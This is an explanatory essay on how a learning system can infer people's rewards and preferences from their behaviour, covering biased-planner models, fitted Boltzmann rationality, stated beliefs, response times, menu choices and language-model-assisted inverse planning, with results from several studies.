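Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a learner that correctly models a person's bias can sometimes infer more from that person than from a perfect planner.

One of their examples is a five-by-five grid of ice with a hole and two rewards, each worth between 0 and 4. The person loses 10 for falling into the hole, and slides sideways on 20% of moves. From certain squares near the hole, a perfect planner moves away from it whichever reward is larger, so a learner can't tell from that move which reward they prefer. An optimist risks falling in and heads for the larger reward, moving up if one is larger and down if the other is. A learner that knows the person is optimistic can therefore tell which reward they prefer.

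In the model, an optimist multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(ω × its value), then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. With ω = 3.16, as in the example, the optimist gives almost no weight to a 10% chance of losing 10 when there is also an 80% chance of gaining 4.

How much a learner can infer about the reward function depends on how much the policy varies with it. Chan and colleagues measure this as the amount by which seeing the policy reduces the learner's uncertainty about the reward. They prove that in some tasks a perfect planner's policy reveals nothing about the reward function, while a biased person's policy reveals it completely. A Boltzmann-rational person's policy can also reveal it completely.

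One study tested eight kinds of departure from perfect planning in 20 random environments, with 64 possible reward functions. With enough data, seven of the eight improved the learner's inferences at some strength of the departure. The exception was a bias that distorts the size of gains and losses.

In a driving simulation, the learner had to pick the right reward function out of four. The table gives its average score as a typical probability for the right function.

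| How far ahead the driver plans | Typical probability given to the true reward function |
|---|---|
| 3 steps | 50% |
| 5 steps | 44% |
| 7 steps | 25% |

A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever the driver's reward function was, so the learner could only guess the reward function. Drivers who planned fewer steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed.

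The learner gets this benefit only if it knows about the bias. When Chan and colleagues' learner instead assumed Boltzmann-rational noise with β = 10, its inferences became much worse, and sometimes worse than if it had ignored the behaviour. With 64 equally likely reward functions, ignoring the behaviour leaves the true one with a probability of 1/64, and a learner can do worse than that only by becoming confident in a wrong answer. Using the wrong model affected the inferences far more than which bias the person had.

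An imperfect model of the person could still help. In many cases, a learner given the type of bias but not its strength did better than one that treated mistakes as random noise. So did a learner that modeled a short-sighted person as discounting the future steeply when the person actually stopped planning after a few steps. But each simulated person had only one bias, and real people may have several at once.

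### Fitting the amount of noise

A simpler improvement is to keep the Boltzmann-rational rule but measure β. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues ask people to pursue a known reward function. They then choose the β that makes those people's responses most probable. They do this separately for each type of feedback, since comparing two routes may be much easier than steering a robot along one.

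Overestimating β is more dangerous than underestimating it. If someone picks an option whose value is 2 lower than the best option's, the probability of that choice under the true reward function is at most 0.14 with β = 1, but less than 0.00005 with β = 5. With β = 5, a single mistake of this size therefore makes the learner almost rule out the true reward function. In simulations, underestimating β did much less harm.

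Fitting β also helped with some systematic biases. It made the learner's errors less serious when simulated people were short-sighted or cared mainly about the most intense moment of an experience, but it didn't help when they were optimists. The best β for an optimist varied with the reward function, so a value measured on one task didn't carry over to others, and the Boltzmann rule didn't fit strong optimism well under any reward function. A learner with the correct model of the bias often did much better than one with a fitted β.

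For extremely short-sighted people, the Boltzmann rule fitted the behaviour well and the best β hardly changed between tasks, but a learner using this rule still did worse than one with the right model. Nearly all the reward functions fitted equally well.

The value of β also affects which kind of feedback is most informative. A demonstration involves many choices, so the learner can infer more from it than from a comparison if the person is careful, but less if they are very noisy. In a study with seven people, Ghosal and colleagues made demonstrations difficult by giving the robot slippery controls. Fitting β improved inferences from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting β helped most when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request.

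### When a richer model is worth it

Treating mistakes as noise is good enough if the person's most common action in every state is also the best one, and the learner only has to find the best policy for the same environment. A richer model is worth using when people repeat the same mistake, as Alice does when she puts off her paper, and the kind of mistake is fairly well known.

A rich model is safest when it includes the simple one as a special case. The learner that allowed for Alice's discounting also allowed for the possibility that she planned well, so it could still have reached the right conclusion if she really hadn't cared about the paper. But it would have needed more evidence, because discounting could also have explained her waiting. Making a model richer in this way reduces misspecification but makes the person's choices more ambiguous.

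A model that assumes one particular bias instead of noise doesn't have this protection. For example, Milli and Dragan's learner did no better when it assumed that people were teaching, even when they were trying to teach.

Horter and colleagues had success in language-model training when they used a lower β for comparisons that looked biased, which fits Ghosal and colleagues' warning about overestimating β. But no value of β could have stopped the learner that Marklund and colleagues described from mistaking means for ends, because changing β would only have made it more or less confident.

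## Extra data and assumptions that narrow the explanations

With a richer model of the person, more explanations fit the same choices, so the learner needs more than those choices to decide between them. Observing the person in a second environment can be enough if the learner already knows how the person plans. Otherwise, the learner must learn about the person's planning, beliefs or second thoughts in some other way, or make assumptions about them.

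### Learning how a person plans

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner itself. To get around the impossibility theorem, they assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the rewards for some tasks are known or that the person's choices are near-optimal.

The learner represents the planner as a neural network that turns a map and a reward function into a policy. If the rewards on some maps are known, the learner adjusts the network until its policies match the person's on those maps. It then freezes the network and adjusts the rewards on the other maps until the policies match there too. If no rewards are known, the learner first trains the network to imitate a perfect planner in simulated tasks, then adjusts the network and the rewards together. The initial training is meant to make the learner settle on a planner close to the perfect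 one.

Shah and colleagues tested this on simulated people in random 14-by-14 grids with rewards or penalties on seven squares. Each test used 8,000 demonstrations. The version with known rewards was given the rewards for 7,000 demonstrations and had to infer them for the other 1,000. There were six kinds of people: a perfect planner, naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, a short-sighted planner, and planners who were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each kind was simulated both with and without Boltzmann noise.

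The table shows how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner would earn by following the inferred rewards. The first two columns average the paper's results for individual kinds of people.

| The learner's planner | People without noise | People with noise | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that imitates a perfect planner | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network that imitates a Boltzmann-rational planner | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
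| Network learned with some known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Network learned from a near-optimal start | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Network learned without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact perfect planner, no network | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions overall, but for people without noise it gained almost nothing over assuming a perfect planner. Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit is small compared with what the learner loses by using a network instead of an exact planner. When the person really was a perfect planner, the exact model scored 98.1%, against 86.9% and 88.5% for the two learned networks. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 86.2%, which its table lists for a different way of training.)

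That conclusion needs qualifying. The exact planner scored between 87% and 99% for every kind of person without noise, but only 8.7% for the noisy versions of the perfect and overconfident planners. An exact planner that allowed for noise might have avoided this drop, but the comparison doesn't include one.

The near-optimal start made the difference between 86.4% and 2.6%, and the learner couldn't have discovered its importance by checking predictions. On new maps, the network without that start predicted 72.4% of the perfect planner's actions, and the one with it only 63.6%. The exact planner, which had inferred the best rewards, predicted 25.7%. (All these figures are low partly because several actions are often equally good.)

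The learner can measure how a person plans only in tasks where the person's rewards are already known, and it must assume that the person plans the same way in other tasks. Near-optimal planning, by contrast, is entirely an assumption.

### Telling a habit from a run of slips

Suppose a woman walks to work by route A four days running, although route B is shorter. A Boltzmann learner that knows she just wants to get to work still predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats each day's choice as independent. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, assume instead that a person picks a whole policy π and sticks to it, with

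P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

where J(π) is the total discounted reward that the policy earns on average. After seeing her take route A, this learner gives more weight to policies that use route A, and predicts it for day five.

They tried this on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks make soup together. In all three kitchens they used, the Boltzmann-rational rule predicted players' actions no better than random guessing. The new method adapted to a player during a game lasting less than three minutes and did nearly as well as a network that had learned to imitate people from far more recordings.

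The learner in these tests was given the reward, which was for delivering soup. Otherwise, a repeated action could have reflected either a habit or a preference. The new model does make a learner draw weaker conclusions from repeated actions. Suppose people have a 73% chance of choosing the better of two routes. If each morning is a fresh choice, four mornings on route A make A more than 50 times as likely as B to be the better route. If the person chose once and kept to it, the ratio is only 2.7, even after a year. The learner avoids overconfidence but still can't determine which route the person prefers. Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to improve reward inference but leave testing this to later work.

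Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, changes the Boltzmann rule differently, by letting β vary from state to state. This can represent someone who is careful at work and careless at home. But behaviour in each state determines only the product of β and the differences in value, so a learner using this model would also need to know some rewards.

### Asking people what they believe

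The simplest way to find out what someone believes is to ask. Manski (2004) argues in *Measuring Expectations* that economists can't rely on choices alone when people act on partial information, and should ask people to state their beliefs as probabilities.

One of Manski's examples is the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they split it that way, and if not, neither gets anything. Many proposers offer half, and experimenters have often taken this as a sign of fairness. Manski considers proposers who want only their own money and proposers who care equally about both payoffs, each with one of three beliefs. With $12 to divide, their best offers are:

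| Believed chance that the responder accepts | Wants own money | Cares about both |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% for nothing to 100% for $6 | $3 | $6 |
| Rises from 0% for nothing to 100% for $6 | $6 | $6 |
| Rises from 0% for nothing to 100% for $12 | $6 | $8 |

Four of the six types offer half, so an offer of half reveals little about what the proposer wants. If the proposer also reports the first or third belief, the offer shows which kind of person they are. With the second belief, both kinds offer $6, so the learner would need a different game to tell them apart.

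Stated beliefs also let us separate the umbrella owner's probability of rain, p, from their dislike, L. If carrying the umbrella shows that pL is 1.2, and the owner says the chance of rain is 20%, then L is 6.

A learner might not need to find out what people believe if their beliefs were usually correct. Manski reports mixed evidence. In an American survey in 1994, people's average estimates of their chance of lacking health insurance a year later were close to the rate in the following year's survey. But men put their chance of a burglary at 16% and women at 17%, when the rates were 5% and 3%. If a learner assumed that these people knew the true rates, it would overestimate how much they minded burglary, by a factor of about three for the men and nearly six for the women. In another survey, 15- and 16-year-olds put their chance of dying before the age of 20 at 20% on average, when the historical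 rate was 0.4%.

Data on people's beliefs can also distinguish patience from pessimism. *Expectations Data in Structural Microeconomic Models* (Koşar and O'Dea, 2022) uses an illustrative model in which someone may save a lot because they care about the distant future or because they expect a small state pension. Asking what pension they expect helps to tell these explanations apart, but the answer applies only to present circumstances. To predict how much they would save after a pension reform, the analyst also needs to know how the reform would change their expectations, and usually has to make an assumption about that.

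### Whether people act on what they say they believe

Stated beliefs help only if people acted on them. *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?* (Wolff and Folli, 2024) collects results from experimental games in which people chose an action and said what they expected the other player to do. The share of actions that were best given the stated belief ranged from 52% to 89%. The 89% comes from games with two options, where choosing at random would give 50%.

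The lowest comes from *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* (Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, 2008), which used 14 games with three options for each player. People's stated beliefs showed deeper strategic thinking than their actions did. Being asked about their beliefs may have made them consider the other player's point of view in a way they hadn't when choosing. If so, a learner that used the answers would be measuring a real belief that played no part in the choice.

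Wolff and Folli have another explanation for why people's choices may not match the beliefs they report. In their model, people hold a spread of possible beliefs and draw one each time they need it, so the belief behind a choice may differ from the belief behind an answer. A football fan, for example, may put their team's chance of winning at 60% now and 33% on the way home, without having learned anything new.

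Wolff and Folli compared people's choices with their stated beliefs in a game. Players picked one of four boxes and won €7 if a randomly chosen earlier participant had picked a different one. About 68% of choices were the best ones given the player's stated belief, compared with 25% expected from random choice. When people had to state their beliefs again after seven seconds, they often gave different answers. Choices matched stated beliefs less often when people were more uncertain, even after allowing for how costly each mistake was. A learner should therefore treat a stated belief as one noisy measurement, and ask more than once if the person seems unsure.

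The link between stated beliefs and choices looks weaker outside the laboratory. *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* (Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues, 2021) matched wealthy investors' survey answers to their holdings. Investors who expected shares to return one percentage point more held only about 0.7 percentage points more of their portfolios in shares. The strength of this relationship also varied with how attentive investors were and how often they traded. A learner that assumed all investors acted fully on their stated beliefs could mistake inattention for fear of risk.

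Granados Samayoa and Albarracín (2025), in *Understanding Belief-Behavior Correspondence*, report an average correlation of only 0.17 between beliefs and behaviour across many fields, and 0.11 for health. Each correlation covers one belief among many influences, so the low averages aren't evidence that people ignore their beliefs. For example, someone may be sure that a vaccine works but have no clinic nearby. A single stated belief therefore helps a learner little unless the learner also models what else the person wants and can do.

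### How long a choice takes

Even when a person's beliefs are known, a learner has to assume something about noise. Suppose a commuter takes the bus on 80 mornings out of 100. The bus might be better by 1 on those mornings, and the train better by 10 on the other 20. The train would then be better by 1.2 on average, although the commuter usually takes the bus. The Boltzmann-rational rule excludes such lopsided noise by assumption.

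Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time will tell*, show that response times can often rule out this explanation. They assume that people decide faster when the difference in value is larger, a pattern psychologists have found in tasks from comparing numbers to choosing favourite colours. If the train were better by 10 on some mornings, the commuter would choose it very quickly then, so slow decisions to take the train count against this explanation.

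Let p be the share of mornings on which the commuter takes the bus, and let F(t) be the share of decisions for an option that take no longer than t. The bus must be at least as good as the train on average if, for every t,

(1 − p) F_train(t) ≤ p F_bus(t)

In words, whatever time limit we pick, the commuter makes at least as many decisions for the bus within it as for the train.

To see why, let D be the bus's lead on a given morning, which is negative when the train is better. The decisions within a time limit are those where D is larger than some d or smaller than −d. The condition therefore means that D is above d at least as often as it is below −d, for every d. The average of D is

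∫ [P(D > d) − P(D < −d)] dd

over all positive d, and this can't be negative if the bracket never is.

If the noise is symmetric, response times also reveal preferences between options that the person has never compared. When the average lead is m, D is above 2m as often as it is below 0, which is on a fraction 1 − p of mornings. So the fastest (1 − p)/p of the bus decisions are those with a lead above 2m, and the response time of the slowest of these shows how large 2m is.

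Suppose the commuter picks the bus over the train 80% of the time, and the fastest quarter of those bus decisions take up to four seconds. They pick the bus over a bicycle 75% of the time, and the fastest third of those decisions take up to three seconds. The longer time for the train comparison means that the bus has a smaller lead over the train than over the bicycle, so the commuter prefers the train to the bicycle. A learner that used only the percentages and assumed equal noise in both comparisons would have inferred the opposite.

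Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that data from any model with symmetric noise, including the Boltzmann-rational rule, meet their first condition as long as people make easier choices faster. An analyst who accepts such a model therefore loses nothing by using the condition instead.

But decision time can reflect more than how close the options are in value. *Understanding Expert Choices Using Decision Time*, which studies editors, points out that experts also use the time to gather information, so their later decisions may be better or worse than their early ones. Habit can also make choices fast, so a smoker who lights up without thinking would appear to strongly prefer smoking. Response times replace an assumption about noise with a measurement, but they measure only how strongly each option attracts the person at the moment of choice.

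### Choosing the menu instead of the meal

People who expect to be tempted may choose differently if they can choose in advance. Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, a doctoral thesis at Berkeley, studies what a learner can infer from choices between menus. It uses a 2001 model by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, in which each item x has a value u(x) that the person sees from a distance and a temptation v(x) that they feel at the table. A menu is worth

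max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(x)

where each maximum runs over the items on the menu. At the table, the person picks the item with the highest u + v.

Suppose a salad has u = 2 and v = 0, and a cake has u = 0 and v = 3. If both are on the menu, the person eats the cake, and the menu is worth 3 − 3 = 0. A menu with only the salad is worth 2, so they would rather eat somewhere that doesn't serve cake. Someone who likes cake, so that it has u = 3 and v = 0 for them, also eats the cake but prefers the menu with both. The two people eat the same meal from either menu, but a single choice between the menus distinguishes them.

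The comparison can also reveal temptation that a person resists. If the cake's v is only 1, the person eats the salad, but the longer menu is worth 2 − 1 = 1, so they would still prefer a menu without the cake.

Milli shows that a learner that ignores temptation can't use what people consume to recover the preferences they had before they were tempted, but that a learner can recover these from comparisons between menus. With n items, the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to n² log n, or n log n for an approximate answer. Ignoring constant factors, an approximate answer for 100 items takes about a hundredth as many comparisons.

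This works only for people who foresee temptation. Alice, who set off for the vegetarian café and ended up with a donut, might have seen no reason to avoid a street with a donut shop. Her menu choices would then have looked like those of someone who is never tempted. The method also assumes that what a person prefers in advance is their real preference, as Evans and colleagues did in the lunch example. Menu comparisons can't show whether that assumption is correct.

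Milli applies a related idea to Twitter, in a study with millions of users. People click, like and reply for many reasons, so the method treats one rarer signal, such as asking not to see a post again, as reliable and uses it to estimate how the other signals relate to whether people value a post. The corrections therefore come from users, whereas the company in the clickbait example relied on its staff's judgement. The result still depends on people using the rarer signal sensibly.

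### When words and choices disagree

Additional kinds of evidence can also conflict with each other. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes a woman who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may be giving in to temptation, or she may have said so to impress her friends. If a learner is confident about each source and multiplies the probabilities as usual, every reward function looks very unlikely, and the most likely one may be meaningless.

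Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend becoming less certain instead. In another of their examples, an assistant must book one of four flights: $1 and nine hours, $2 and five hours, $6 and two hours, or $9 and one hour. The traveller says she wants the shortest flight but has usually bought cheap ones. The reward function inferred from her statement weights hours nine times as heavily as dollars, which makes the $9 flight best. The one inferred from her purchases reverses the weights, which makes the $1 flight best. With equal weights, the $2 flight would be best, although it is not the best under either inferred function. The assistant should keep such compromises in mind and ask before it books.

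### Assuming that people make sense

Philosophers asked what an interpreter has to assume long before anyone built such a learner. In the 1970s Donald Davidson asked how we could understand a stranger's words and beliefs from behaviour alone. His answer was the *principle of charity*, which says that we should interpret the stranger as mostly right about the world by our own standards. David Lewis, in *Radical Interpretation* (1974), imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and have to work out what he believes, wants and means. Lewis extended charity to desires, so we should assume that Karl believes and wants what we would think reasonable for someone with his history. A separate principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does.

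These principles count heavily against the reversed smoker, who wants the worst for herself and plans badly enough to avoid it. But they can conflict. If we try to make sense of a smoker's actions, we conclude that she wants to smoke, whereas if we try to give her reasonable desires, we conclude that she wants to be healthy and keeps failing to act on that desire. Shah and colleagues' near-optimality assumption includes only the first kind of charity, since it assumes that people choose nearly optimally but allows them to want anything.

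Davidson argued that charity isn't optional, because if we interpreted someone as wrong about almost everything, we would lose our reason for thinking that they had beliefs at all. His argument supports assuming broad agreement, but it leaves open whether any particular choice is a mistake. Because a charitable learner judges people by our standards, it may also mistake an unusual taste for an error. It could decide that a climber who goes without ropes has misjudged the danger, when the climber knows the risk and enjoys it.

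### Language models as a source of explanations

Language models have learned a lot from what people write about one another's motives, so researchers have begun using them to generate candidate explanations. AutoToM and the system that writes people's behaviour as short programs both do this. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) combines a language model with an explicit calculation using Bayes' rule. The language model generates hypotheses about what a person wants and estimates how likely each action would be under each hypothesis. The calculation then uses these estimates to update the probability of each hypothesis.

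Their first study resembles the food-truck experiment. A person passes an open Chinese restaurant, walks on until they can see that the Japanese restaurant is closed, and goes back to eat Chinese food. The natural conclusion is that they like Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican, which was also available. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, proposed 20 hypotheses, and each started with a probability of 5%. The combined method raised the probability of the correct hypothesis to 48.4%. GPT-4o alone gave it 11.9% when a single prompt told it to reason step by step, and 1.2% when asked directly. Two other prompting methods raised the probability that the person liked Chinese food best, because the person ate Chinese food.

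When the Japanese restaurant was open and the person still turned back, the combined method gave the same hypothesis only 0.3%. It gave 41.8% to three others: that the person chose at random, chose for convenience, or chose between Chinese and Japanese food based on their plans after lunch.

The language model saves researchers from listing every motive in advance, so the learner is less likely to leave out the true explanation. But it doesn't measure anything about the person. In the main results, all 20 hypotheses started with equal probabilities, but the researchers also tried letting the language model set them. That makes the learner rely on how people write about motives. If people write about smokers mainly as addicts who want to quit, the learner would start with a low probability that someone smokes because they enjoy it, even if that person says so.
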